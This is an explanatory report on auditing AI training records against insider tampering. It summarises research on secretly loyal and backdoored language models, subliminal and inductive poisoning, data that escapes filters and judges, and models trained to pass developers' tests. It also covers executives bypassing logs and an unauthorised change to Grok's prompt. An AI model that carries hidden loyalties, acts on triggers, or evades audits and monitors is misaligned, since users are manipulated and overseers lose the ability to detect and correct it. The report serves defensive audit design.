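The classifier could still make mistakes. An insider who knows which classifier the proof will use can rewrite the harmful examples until they pass, and the developer can then truthfully prove that the classifier flagged nothing. The auditor could make this harder by following the order used by Liang and colleagues, in which the developer commits to the dataset before the auditor chooses the classifier. But the developer would have to see the classifier to run it, so insiders could prepare for it next time.

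A person reading the data might notice something nobody had thought to test for, such as a strange phrase that recurs in unrelated conversations. A zero-knowledge proof establishes only the properties it was written to check, so the more of the data it hides, the more the audit depends on someone having anticipated the attack.

As a compromise, the developer could disclose part of the data. The auditor could choose random conversations from the Merkle tree and read them at the developer's offices, while proofs covered the rest. Akgül and colleagues suggest alternating private periods of training with public ones, in which outsiders can reconstruct the batches. Their private mode added only about 6% to the proving time, so a developer would save little time with the public one. An insider who knew the schedule would put the harmful data in a private period, so the auditor should choose which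 periods to open only after the developer has committed to all of them.

The developer would also have to keep the hidden data, because a court or regulator might order it to open the commitments years later. If the developer deleted the files, the proof would still verify, so the proof alone would not reveal the deletion.

| | Zero-knowledge proofs | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| What it can prove | Every update followed the declared method and used committed data | A machine with known software turned certain inputs into certain weights |
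| What the auditor must trust | The cryptography and its setup, the starting weights, and the condition chosen for the proof | The chip's maker, the measured software, the starting weights, and everyone with physical access |
| Cost | 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA update for Akgül and colleagues; about 250 seconds for VeriLoRA | 3% to 6% more running time for Akgül and colleagues; less than 8% for Atlas |
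| Largest model tested | 13 billion parameters, for single LoRA updates in VeriLoRA | About 2 billion parameters, in Atlas |

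## The case that a complete record would still not reveal harmful data

Suppose all 40 of run 17's files match their hashes, a proof covers every update, and the auditor can read everything. The auditor may still find nothing wrong, because researchers have trained models to favour a person or a country using examples that look ordinary. A sceptic would therefore spend the effort on examining the model, because every successful attack has to change how the model behaves, whether or not it leaves visible signs in the data.

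### When the harmful data is easy to read

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 to serve a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out, and at most once in 100 trials when the conversation concerned a different politician.

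Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by sending messages and reading the replies. In the static trials, they used fixed prompts and five techniques, such as asking about the loyalty directly or writing the start of the model's answer for it. Without knowing the principal, the auditor detected nothing in 3,150 replies from seven models (the three above and four variants), even when told what activated the loyalty. When the auditor did know the principal, direct questioning worked in 17% of replies from the 7-billion-parameter model, but several other techniques found nothing.

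Petri, an automated auditing program that holds longer conversations, could not reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones even when it was given the principal's identity. Its results differed between the two only when it was also given what activated the loyalty. Even then the results were confusing, because the smallest loyal model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of audits, compared with 70% for its untouched version.

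An auditor could test one suspected principal after another, but would have to pair each one with every possible activating condition. With 100 possible principals, 50 conditions and 20 automated audits of each pair, the auditor would need 100,000 audits.

Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and had an AI monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each mix. The monitor rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. Its instructions did not mention the politician or secret loyalties.

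| Poisoned share of the mix | Poisoned conversations expected among 100 | Conversations given the top rating | Poisoned ones among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

These counts are very small. When one of three top-rated conversations is poisoned, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of top-rated conversations that are poisoned runs from 6% to 79%. Across the three samples, the monitor gave its top rating to 9 of roughly 22 poisoned conversations and 6 of roughly 278 ordinary ones.

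If those rates held for run 17, and an insider had hidden 250 such conversations among the 48,200, a monitor that read them all would flag about 100 poisoned conversations and 1,000 clean ones. A few people could read those 1,100 within days. A random sample of 100 would have only a 41% chance of containing even one poisoned conversation, so the auditor needs the whole dataset.

Lamerton and Roger also used a lot of data to install the loyalty, about 60,000 conversations, including examples of when to refuse. A simple backdoor, in which a set phrase produced a set reply, reached full strength after fewer than 900 examples. If a broader loyalty needs still more data, an insider will find it harder to hide.

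However, the poisoned conversations were unusually easy to recognise because they encouraged political violence. Lamerton and Roger warn that a monitor might miss subtler training data entirely.

### Data that looks harmless

#### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues published the first experiments showing subliminal learning in 2025. In these experiments, a model with a hidden preference, such as a preference for owls, generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists acquired the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "845, 778, 982" as an example of such a sequence. A person who read thousands of these lists would not detect the preference.

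A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Its answer to a number question is u + v, and its fondness for owls is u. Both weights start at 1. Someone copies the model and raises the copy's u to 2, which makes it fonder of owls and changes its number answer from 2 to 3. The original model then trains on the copy's number answers, which raises both its weights equally until they add up to 3, at 1.5 each. Its fondness for owls has risen from 1 to 1.5, although its training data contained only the number 3.

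The transfer happens because the two models use the same weights for the same purposes. If another model used separate weights for numbers and owls, the number 3 would not affect its preference for owls. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same one, which fits this explanation. For this reason, the 20,000 conversations from checkpoint 6 would deserve attention in run 17. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA. If that is right, the effect poses less risk to a developer that trains all of a model's weights.

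#### Facts that are harmless one at a time

Inductive backdoors rely on generalisation. As Banerjee and Aarne explain, Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can acquire both a trigger and a harmful behaviour from examples that contain neither. In a related experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples that each contained only an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

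Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had more success detecting harmful examples in two of Betley and colleagues' datasets. An AI judge told exactly what to look for flagged every one, with almost no false alarms. A comparison of word frequencies caught all of them in one dataset and none in the other. An auditor could therefore recognise at least some of this data if they knew what to look for, but might otherwise miss it.

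#### Data that passes an informed filter

Draganov and colleagues' own attack defeated even the informed judge. They gave a model a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They discarded every answer in which their filters found any trace of the target. The remaining United Kingdom dataset included a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, with the answer "59°".

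Other models that trained on these answers often named the target when asked for their favourite religion, leader or country. Unlike subliminal learning, the effect carried over between unrelated model families. The judge was given the method, the target and the model that had written the data, but flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A judge without that information flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so its flags were weak evidence of poisoning.

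The following figures show how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on the remaining data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Examples flagged by the informed judge removed | Every answer rewritten by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
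| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The experiment has only limited implications for run 17. Every example in its datasets was poisoned, and in further tests the effect's strength depended on the poisoned share of the data. An insider who could add only 250 conversations to 48,200 might achieve very little this way, and would probably need to control a whole source. The models also acquired only a preference, which is much less than a plan to serve someone. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human readers could spot a pattern that the judge missed.

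#### Scores that carry a trait

The equivalent problem in reinforcement learning is harder to see because the tampering leaves no text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a model only on its own outputs, which a separate judge model scored. They report that the judge's hidden trait reached the trained model through the scores.

In the earlier example of a tampered grader, an auditor could find the line of code that rewarded one company's cloud service. If the grader is instead a model with a hidden trait, there is no such line to find, and the record could contain every attempt, every score and the grader's hash and still look normal.

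#### Data that is harmful only in combination

An auditor might test a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it and watching for changes. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that such a test can miss a backdoor. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a model instructed to answer in German had written for a user called Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

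Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression as a possible explanation. Suppose the strength of the German habit is 3a + b, where a measures how strongly the model connects German with number tasks and b how strongly it connects German with the name Michael. The factor of 3 reflects an assumption that the task is the more prominent feature. Every poisoned example contains both features and has a target strength of 1. Training tends to produce small weights, and the smallest pair that fits is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. On an ordinary question that mentions Michael, only b contributes, so the habit has a strength of 0.1 and is barely noticeable.

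The clean examples contain the number task without the name, and their target strength is 0. To fit them, a has to fall to 0, which forces b up to 1. The model therefore learns from the clean data to respond to the name rather than the task.

The same thing happened, more weakly, with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. When they mixed in clean examples, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under that instruction but did not change under a normal one. An auditor who had approved each dataset separately would have had no reason to object to the mixture.

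### Why a small amount can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents taught models of four sizes to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were too few. Because the larger models trained on more text, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data but only 0.00016% of the largest's.

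A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the association. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn a pattern. The result held in fine-tuning too. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data for an 8-billion-parameter model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked.

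Auditors who rely on sampling are less likely to find a fixed number of poisoned conversations in a larger dataset. If 250 of 48,200 conversations are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If the dataset is a hundred times larger but still contains 250 poisoned conversations, a sample of the same size has a 5% chance.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors and left open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Lamerton and Roger's use of 60,000 conversations suggests that it does. Souly and colleagues also found that when they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data. This helps replay checks a little, because they are weakest against an insider who concentrates the data in very few updates.

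#### How accurate a filter has to be

Banerjee and Aarne apply these numbers to filtering pre-training data. They consider a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, and assume the 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens in all, are enough for a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant about 287 million tokens for enough to get through, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker needs to plant 29 million.

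Souly and colleagues give the average length of their documents as 1,680 tokens, not 1,150. Using that length would raise the first figure to 420 million and leave the conclusion unchanged, but the 1.2-megabyte file in run 17 could then hold only about 180 of the 250 documents. The calculation also assumes that the filter never removes good data. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of the good data would discard a trillion tokens.

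The same arithmetic gives a different result for a small post-training dataset. An insider would have to submit 250,000 conversations to get 250 past a filter that catches 99.9%, and that is about five times as many as run 17's dataset contains. Even with a 99% filter, the insider would have to submit 25,000, which other staff would probably notice.

But the arithmetic treats the filter's accuracy as fixed, and an insider can write data to get past the filter. If the filter caught 6% of the poisoned data, slightly more than the informed judge managed against *Phantom Transfer*, the insider would need to submit only 266 conversations. Disguising the data well therefore matters much more than submitting a lot of it, and a filter's score on known attacks is weak evidence of how it would perform against a new one.

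### Examining the model instead

If the data can look innocent, an auditor might do better to examine the model's internal activity. Lamerton and Roger only exchanged messages with their model, but they point to earlier work in which a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, detected backdoored models. It is still unknown whether a probe would work on a model that an attacker had trained to evade it.

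Some tests of whole models have also succeeded. At Anthropic, a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that engaged in overt sabotage and flagged neither of two benign ones. A secret loyalty would be harder to find because it is meant to stay hidden until it can be useful.

Draganov and colleagues recommend examining models more closely, but their own audits had mixed results. When they questioned a model with a simple preference for Reagan, a second AI flagged it as suspicious every time, but it also flagged a clean model 30% of the time. Questioning worked much less well when the preference needed a trigger to activate it, and scores from the auditing tool Petri barely distinguished any of the poisoned models from the clean one.

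The evidence therefore doesn't support replacing records with model tests. An auditor who examines only the model has to guess the principal or the trigger, much as an auditor who reads the data has to guess what harmful data looks like. Davidson's Plan A includes both kinds of check, and each can provide clues for the other.

### How records help when nobody recognises the data

#### Clues for the auditors

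In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested how well auditors could find a hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and searching the data was one of the techniques that helped. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

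The exercise doesn't isolate the value of the data, because the fourth team lacked both the data and the weights. The training data also included documents that openly described the reward models' flaws, so a search could find them. The exercise is good evidence that access to data helps when the data contains readable clues, but it doesn't show whether access helps with data like that in *Phantom Transfer*.

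Even a weak clue could make model tests more effective. In Lamerton and Roger's static trials, knowing the principal raised detection above zero. An auditor who noticed that one politician appeared unusually often in a dataset could test that name first as a possible principal.

#### Checking where the text came from

The harmless-looking text in these experiments came from a model with an instruction or trait that nobody could see in the output. The instructions were in plain language, so an auditor can read them if the provenance record for synthetic data includes the exact prompt as well as the name of the model.

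An insider could enter a false prompt in the record. The auditor could catch this by rerunning the recorded model with the recorded prompt and random seed, then comparing the results with the stored conversations. If the insider had used a different prompt, the text would usually differ. Suppose 250 of the 20,000 conversations from checkpoint 6 came from a secret prompt. If the auditor regenerated 240 conversations chosen at random, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them came from the secret prompt. This check works only if the software produces exactly the same text each time it runs with the same inputs.

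If someone had built the preference into checkpoint 6 itself, the auditor could still regenerate the conversations exactly, and would have to examine checkpoint 6's manifest and perhaps those of the models before it. The same applies to a judge that passes on a trait through its scores. An auditor can't regenerate text that people wrote, or text from a supplier who won't share its model.

#### Searching again after an incident

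Records become more useful once investigators know what the model does. Banerjee and Aarne think it is easier to find the data behind a known behaviour than to filter out everything harmful in advance, though they list the former as an open problem. For example, a whistleblower might reveal a password, and investigators could search every dataset for it within hours. If the password never appeared in the data, they could use data attribution methods to estimate which training examples contributed to the behaviour.

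Investigators could also trace a problem forward to later models. If they learned that checkpoint 6 had a secret loyalty, they could use the manifests to find every later run that used its conversations, scores or weights. Without those records, the developer would have to treat every later model as suspect.

The developer could then retrain without the suspect source. This works even if nobody discovers which examples were harmful or why. If the behaviour disappears after retraining, that source probably contributed to it.

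With 40 inputs and no suspect, investigators might split the inputs in half, train on each half, and keep dividing whichever half produced the behaviour. If one input were responsible, they would find it in about six rounds, since six halvings are enough for up to 64 inputs. Clarke and colleagues' results show that this could fail if the poisoned data landed in one half and the clean data that activates it in the other, because neither half would then produce the behaviour. Leaving out one input at a time would be safer but would take up to 40 training runs. The developer can do this only if it has kept all the data and the settings that determined the mix.

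None of this prevents the original harm. Investigators have nothing to search for until someone notices a model's loyalty, and a capable model might do serious damage before then.

### Which kinds of tampering a record exposes

The strength of this case depends on how an insider tampers with the training. An authorised signer can approve harmful data, so an approval in the record doesn't show that the data is harmless.

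| Tampering | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| An unregistered dataset | An unlisted file in the storage log, or a failed replay |
| Examples that contain a password or openly favour the principal | The content, if a person or a monitor reads it |
| Facts that are harmless one at a time | The content, if the reader knows what to look for |
| Text or scores from a model with a hidden preference | That model's prompt, or its own manifest |
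| Data that is harmful only in combination | A test that uses the full mix listed in the manifest |
| Disguised data from an outside supplier with no record of how it was made | Nothing, until someone discovers the behaviour |

A complete record helps most against unregistered datasets, because an auditor can tell that a file shouldn't be there without understanding its contents. It also pushes insiders from the easiest attacks towards disguised ones, which have so far had weaker effects.

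How much protection that gives depends on whether disguised data can install a real loyalty. Lamerton and Roger needed tens of thousands of conversations that a monitor could often recognise. The data in *Phantom Transfer* escaped recognition, but it installed a preference that showed when someone asked the model for its favourites. Davidson's note for Forethought lists as an open research question whether innocent-looking data could teach a model sophisticated malicious behaviour. If it can, an auditor who reads a complete record may well miss its most dangerous data.

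## Who would hold the keys, and whether leadership could bypass the log

An engineer who wants to tamper with training has to defeat the log or find a gap in it, but a chief executive may only have to give an order, for example to pause the log for maintenance, reassign someone who objects, or train a model on machines the log doesn't cover. An auditor can't recognise even obviously harmful data if it never enters the log.

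### Whether safeguards would hold against a leader

Davidson and colleagues want security that holds against the most senior insiders, but concede that a leader seeking power could remove many of the protections they propose. They still expect the protections to help. Some would be terms in a contract with a government, which a company can't change alone. Others would benefit other powerful people, who would resist losing them. A leader would also have little excuse to drop a safeguard that barely slows researchers down. And many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even a removable obstacle could prevent most attempts.

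The argument about opportunity applies well to training logs. An executive who could have a loyalty added to a model with one message might be tempted, but having to replace two signers and explain a gap to an outside auditor first would give them several chances to reconsider. The argument that removing a safeguard has consequences for a leader is weaker, because it depends on other people noticing. If only the company can see the log, nobody outside would know to object when it is paused for a weekend.

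Colleagues may also fail to object. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, among other corporate scandals, as a precedent for abuse by executives. Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during official tests but polluted more on the road, and the deception lasted for years although it needed many people's work. In a 2025 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson said that chief executives of AI companies face few effective checks in practice. He described how a post-training team could add an unreported final stage of training and, if the team could read the testers' code, teach the model to pass the company's tests. Keeping that code from the trainers would help, but an executive in charge of both teams could order the testers to share it.

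Defenders have some advantages even against an executive. Few executives would do the technical work themselves, so most would have to instruct an engineer or an AI system. If the company logs conversations with its AI systems, reviewers can read the executives' instructions, which is much easier than checking everything the systems do. But an executive can speak to an engineer in person, or use a copy of the model whose conversations aren't logged.

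A secret loyalty also has to serve someone, and a company has few top executives to test for. In the earlier example, testing a model for 100 possible principals took 100,000 automated audits, so testing it for ten executives would take 10,000. An executive could make testing harder by choosing a relative, a company or a political cause as the principal.

Models from different developers could also check one another, as Davidson suggested on AXRP, since one executive is unlikely to control two companies. This would work less well if one company's models were much more capable than the others. It matters who holds the keys because all these defences require a record or a model that the executive can't alter.

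### Possible key holders

Two groups would hold signing keys for a training log. The staff responsible for an input would sign its provenance record, so they would need to know something about the input. Outside co-signers would sign the root of the whole log at regular intervals, after checking that it extends the previous root. They would need no access to the data and little knowledge of machine learning, so a developer could appoint several.

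The security team is a natural choice to approve records because it understands the systems and can respond at any hour, but the chief executive controls its budget and can replace its head. To limit what any one team can do, Davidson and colleagues would have different teams write the model specification, write the code that turns it into data, produce the data and train the model. They acknowledge that two people could still conspire. An executive may also be able to instruct all the teams.

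The board can usually dismiss a chief executive, unless the chief executive controls the votes that elect the board. Directors meet too rarely to approve every training run, but they could approve changes to the logging rules and to the list of key holders.

An outside auditor doesn't report to the executive, but the company usually pays the auditor and can replace them. The auditor's contract could require the company to notify a regulator before ending it.

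A developer can't dismiss a public body that holds a key. However, Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people who might use AI to seize power, and a model could be secretly loyal to a government. No government should therefore be able to approve changes alone.

Nobody can bribe or threaten tamper-resistant hardware, but someone has to install and update it. A device that signs whatever its owner sends offers no protection from the owner. A device is more useful if it enforces a simple rule, such as refusing to sign a root that conflicts with an earlier one.

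Several holders together can make up for one another's weaknesses. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, that co-sign public logs. Separate custodians keep the devices, which makes it harder to coerce TrustFabric, the team behind the network. The devices run open-source software, and a public log records their updates. But because one team is behind all 15 devices, they are less independent than devices from 15 organisations would be.

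### A three-of-five signature

In a threshold signature scheme, several people hold shares of one signing key, and a set number of them must act together to sign. In a three-of-five scheme, any three of the five holders can sign.

Suppose a toy signature is the remainder when the secret key times the root of the log is divided by 101. The key is 42. A set-up program hides it in the curve f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x², gives each of five people the value at a different x from 1 to 5, and deletes the original key. The shares, taken as remainders after division by 101, are 50, 64, 84, 9 and 41. Any three shares determine the curve and therefore the key, but two reveal nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve of this form that fits them both.

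To sign the root 22 from the earlier Merkle tree, the holders of the first three shares each multiply their share by 22 and take the remainder, which gives 90, 95 and 30. They combine these as 3 × 90 − 3 × 95 + 30 = 15. Signing with the full key gives the same result, since 42 × 22 = 924 leaves a remainder of 15, but the holders never had to reassemble the key. Anyone could work out the key from the signature in this toy version, but real schemes use arithmetic that makes this infeasible.

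Now suppose the head of security, the head of training and the general counsel hold the first three shares, while a director and an outside auditor hold the others. The first three all report to the chief executive. If the executive tells them to sign, they produce 15, the same signature any other three holders would produce, so the cryptography gives no protection against that executive.

If k of n holders must sign, anyone who controls k of them can approve anything, and anyone who controls more than n − k can block everything. In a three-of-five scheme, controlling three holders is enough to do both. Requiring four signatures would force the executive to persuade the director or the auditor, but two absent holders could then stop all approvals. Another option is to require two signatures from inside the company and one from outside.

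Separate signatures make such rules easy to enforce. They also show who approved what, which a combined signature may not. The list of key holders must be logged too. Otherwise an executive could replace the outside holder with a subordinate just before asking for a signature.

### Logs that show different histories

Website security offers the best-tested model for a log whose operator might cheat. Companies called certificate authorities issue website certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular site. Attackers have stolen authorities' keys and used them to impersonate popular sites. Certificate Transparency makes this easier to detect by putting certificates in public append-only logs, where site owners can look for certificates they didn't request. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the logs help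 people find false certificates but don't prevent them.

A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different readers, which is called a split view. Suppose two auditors both hold the root 63 from when the toy log contained only D1 to D4. The log now has eight entries, and D8 is a harmful dataset. The developer shows one auditor the real log, with the root 22, and shows the other a version in which a harmless file with the fingerprint 51 replaces D8. In that version, the last pair gives 11 instead of 36, the right half of the tree gives 52, and the root is 97.

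Each auditor checks that the new log extends the old one. For the first auditor, 63 and 27 combine to 22, as they did earlier. For the second, 63 and 52 combine to 97. Both checks succeed, so the auditors discover the fraud only when they compare roots and find two different ones for logs of the same length. If the developer signed both roots, the pair is strong evidence of misconduct.

If one auditor has seen a longer version of the log than the other, they can't compare the roots directly, so they ask the developer to prove that the longer version extends the shorter one. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes, and a developer who has split the log can't produce it.

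However, someone has to compare the roots. Laurie wrote in an earlier draft that comparing them would efficiently expose a log that shows inconsistent views. In the later version, Laurie and colleagues warn that such a log can defeat the checks they describe, and they leave the remedy to other systems. Outside co-signers are one such remedy.

Certificate Transparency also gives certificate authorities a reason to use the logs, because browsers can reject unlogged certificates. A training log needs a similar incentive, because if unlogged models work as well as logged ones, an executive can bypass the log without altering it. The machines that serve a model could require proof that its manifest is in the co-signed log before loading it, or a government customer could require that proof before using the model.

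### What outside co-signers add

In *Keeping Authorities “Honest or Bust” with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed that many independent parties sign each new state of a log before anyone relies on it. An attacker who steals the operator's key then also has to corrupt enough co-signers, or show them the false entry and risk exposure. The paper compares this arrangement to a Ulysses pact, in which people bind themselves in advance. A chief executive could likewise commit to cosigning before having any reason to bypass the log.

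Co-signers can check the dates and order of entries. They can also check that each version number of a piece of software has only one program. A training log could apply the same rule to models, which would make it harder for a developer to give most customers the audited model and one ministry a different model under the same name. But co-signers don't judge the contents of entries, so other people have to examine them, as transparency.dev notes for the logs it describes.

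In a post to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds public logs, Möller calculated how many signatures are needed to rule out a split view. A majority can be too few if one co-signer is dishonest. Suppose a log has five co-signers, one of them dishonest, and readers accept any root with three signatures. The developer sends root 22 to two honest co-signers and root 97 to the other two honest ones. The dishonest co-signer signs both, so each root has three signatures and readers accept both.

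If readers require four signatures, this attack fails because each root gets only three. Any two groups of four chosen from five co-signers share at least three members, so the developer would need three dishonest co-signers to get two conflicting roots accepted. However, the log stops whenever two co-signers are unavailable. Möller calculates that a log needs at least four co-signers to operate safely when one is unavailable.

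Large groups of co-signers are feasible. In tests by Syta and colleagues, more than 8,000 co-signers jointly signed a statement in about two seconds, and the combined signature was about the size of an ordinary one. The method doesn't carry over directly to post-quantum signatures, but a training log would need far fewer co-signers, so they could sign separately. Ten ML-DSA signatures take up less than 50 kilobytes.

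WhatsApp already has an outsider check its log of which encryption key belongs to which user, since a false key could let someone intercept messages. Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, in *Auditing Key Transparency*, describe how the internet company Cloudflare checks that each new state of the log is unique and follows the previous one. This shows that a large company can let an outsider verify a sensitive log in routine operation. But the arrangement relies on Cloudflare, and a training log that even a chief executive must not be able to bypass should have several co-signers.

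### Why commitments must come before training

Co-signers have to receive the hash of a manifest before the run starts. Otherwise, an executive can decide which inputs to declare after seeing the finished model. Replaying the run would expose a simple omission, but a forger who knows the final weights can also invent a training history that leads to them, as the attacks on proof-of-learning showed. A forger can't work backward this way before training, because nobody knows the final weights yet.

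A co-signer's dated signature shows that the manifest existed by a certain time, but not that training came later. To show that it did, the co-signer could respond to each commitment with a new random number, which the run would have to use to set the order of its examples. A model that depends on that number must have come from a later run, and an auditor could confirm the dependence with a replay check. The developer could still train a secretly loyal model first and use it as the starting point for the logged run, so the starting weights need a manifest too.

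A new design for website certificates follows a similar order, which transparency.dev summarises as "Log first, then sign". The certificate authority adds an entry to its log and collects co-signatures. The certificate then contains a proof that the entry is in the log. A developer could apply the same rule to training by having the job scheduler start a run only when it receives proof that a co-signed log contains the manifest. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts don't exist in advance, so the developer could commit to each batch before the update that uses it.

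The developer could also publish the root every hour, so that anyone can keep a copy. Publishing it even when nothing has changed would hide how many runs the company starts and make any pause obvious.

Someone who steals the dating service's key can sign a statement with a false date. Syta and colleagues address this by having co-signers reject dates that differ too much from their own clocks. The thief could then backdate a manifest only within a short window, unless enough co-signers helped.

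### Small runs in large compute accounts

A developer could try to find unlogged training by comparing its manifests with its compute accounts, which record how much GPU time each project used. This would probably reveal a second large training run, but it would be much less likely to reveal a small fine-tuning run.

In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee estimated that researchers had used about 10 million tokens to give a model a simple backdoor, and that fine-tuning on that much text through a commercial service would cost about $30. He suggested that a sophisticated loyalty might take at least a hundred times as much.

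Training typically takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^19 operations. At 400 trillion operations a second, that is about 42 GPU-hours. A company with 100,000 GPUs has 2.4 million GPU-hours each day, so the run would use about 0.002% of one day's capacity. A run a hundred times larger would use 0.17%. Either run could easily go unnoticed among failed jobs and compute-accounting errors.

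Random weight snapshots taken by the chips could also miss short runs. A list of every job would be more useful than a total of the hours, because even a tiny job would need its own manifest. But the list would be long, since Davidson and colleagues note that technical staff often fine-tune models in their research. They suggest logging all fine-tuning or automatically testing each model afterwards, but warn that the training might teach a model to pass the tests. An insider might also copy the weights to machines elsewhere and train them there, which the company's records would not show.

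The company therefore also needs a check when it deploys a model. An unlogged model on a researcher's machine can do only limited harm, but the danger grows if the company gives it to customers or uses it to write training data or develop the next model. Banerjee recommends that independent teams approve each new main model and that the company keep an unalterable record of the approvals.

He also thinks an attacker's easiest route may be to make a real improvement to the compromised model, so that colleagues want to deploy it. The signers might then approve it willingly because it scores better than the model it replaces. They should therefore check where the weights came from before considering the scores.

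On the AXRP podcast, Davidson proposed that companies send copies of their weights to a secure outside store, where investigators could test them years later with better methods. An executive couldn't then destroy the evidence by deleting the model. The store's staff would have to compare the hash of their copy with the hash of the model in use. As Davidson acknowledged, a company would have some room to cheat if it could report a hash for weights it wasn't running.

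### Gaps a designer has to close

| Gap | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unlogged runs | A scheduler that requires a logged manifest, and a check of every model before use | Runs on outside machines, whose output may return as training data |
| A different model deployed | Regular comparison of the running model's hash with the logged one, under outside supervision | False reports from whoever controls the serving machines |
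| Harmful data, properly signed | Independent reviewers, and stored data that investigators can search again | Disguised data that no reviewer recognises |
| Altered logging software | Separately administered records, and outside review of each software change | A flaw that several systems share |
| Emergency overrides | A short time limit, immediate notice to outsiders and a later audit | Harm done before the audit |
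| Pressured signers | Holders in different organisations and countries, with protection if they refuse | Pressure on enough holders at once |

A bug in the checking software can defeat sound rules without any help from an insider. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a program that let users require evidence from several logs, in case an attacker had compromised one. The program counted entries instead of separate logs, so one compromised log could meet the requirement by supplying several entries. An insider could introduce a similar bug and call it a mistake. Auditors should test the checker with records it ought to reject, and preferably use a second checker that someone else wrote.

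A company would need some form of emergency override in case a deployed model gives out dangerous instructions while the co-signers are offline. It should first consider returning to an earlier model that is already in the log, since this needs no new training. If it has to train an unlogged model, it could limit where the model runs and automatically notify the co-signers, who could later demand the full record. The company should also count its overrides, because a leader could bypass the log by repeatedly declaring emergencies.

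Requiring signatures before a model can go into service also helps honest signers who are under pressure. They can stop the model by doing nothing, which carries less personal risk than raising an alarm. Someone under threat may still sign, and the signature will be valid. Choosing key holders in several countries makes it harder for one company or government to pressure enough of them, although a large shareholder or a powerful state might still manage it.

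### A change outside the training log

The xAI incident of May 2025 shows how someone can change a model's behaviour without training it. On 14 May, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began inserting claims about violence against white South Africans into unrelated conversations. xAI said the change was unauthorised and violated company policies.

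Even a perfect log of the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the weights hadn't changed. The company already had a review process, but someone could change the live prompt without completing it. People noticed quickly because Grok's odd answers were public. A subtler instruction, or one in a private service for a single customer, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

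xAI published its prompts and promised further checks on employees' changes and a round-the-clock monitoring team. Outsiders can read a published prompt, but they also need evidence that the live system uses it. A deployment manifest could help by listing the hashes of the prompt, the weights and any filters, along with who approved each one. The serving machines would load only the listed files, so a change would require signatures or leave a record of an override.

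xAI's statement didn't identify who made the change. On AXRP, Davidson accused Musk of altering Grok's prompts to promote political views he liked, but that is Davidson's description and not a finding about the May incident. Had signatures been compulsory, investigators would at least have known whose keys approved the new prompt. Checks that apply only to employees would do little to restrain an owner who can order a change.

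### How long the signatures would last

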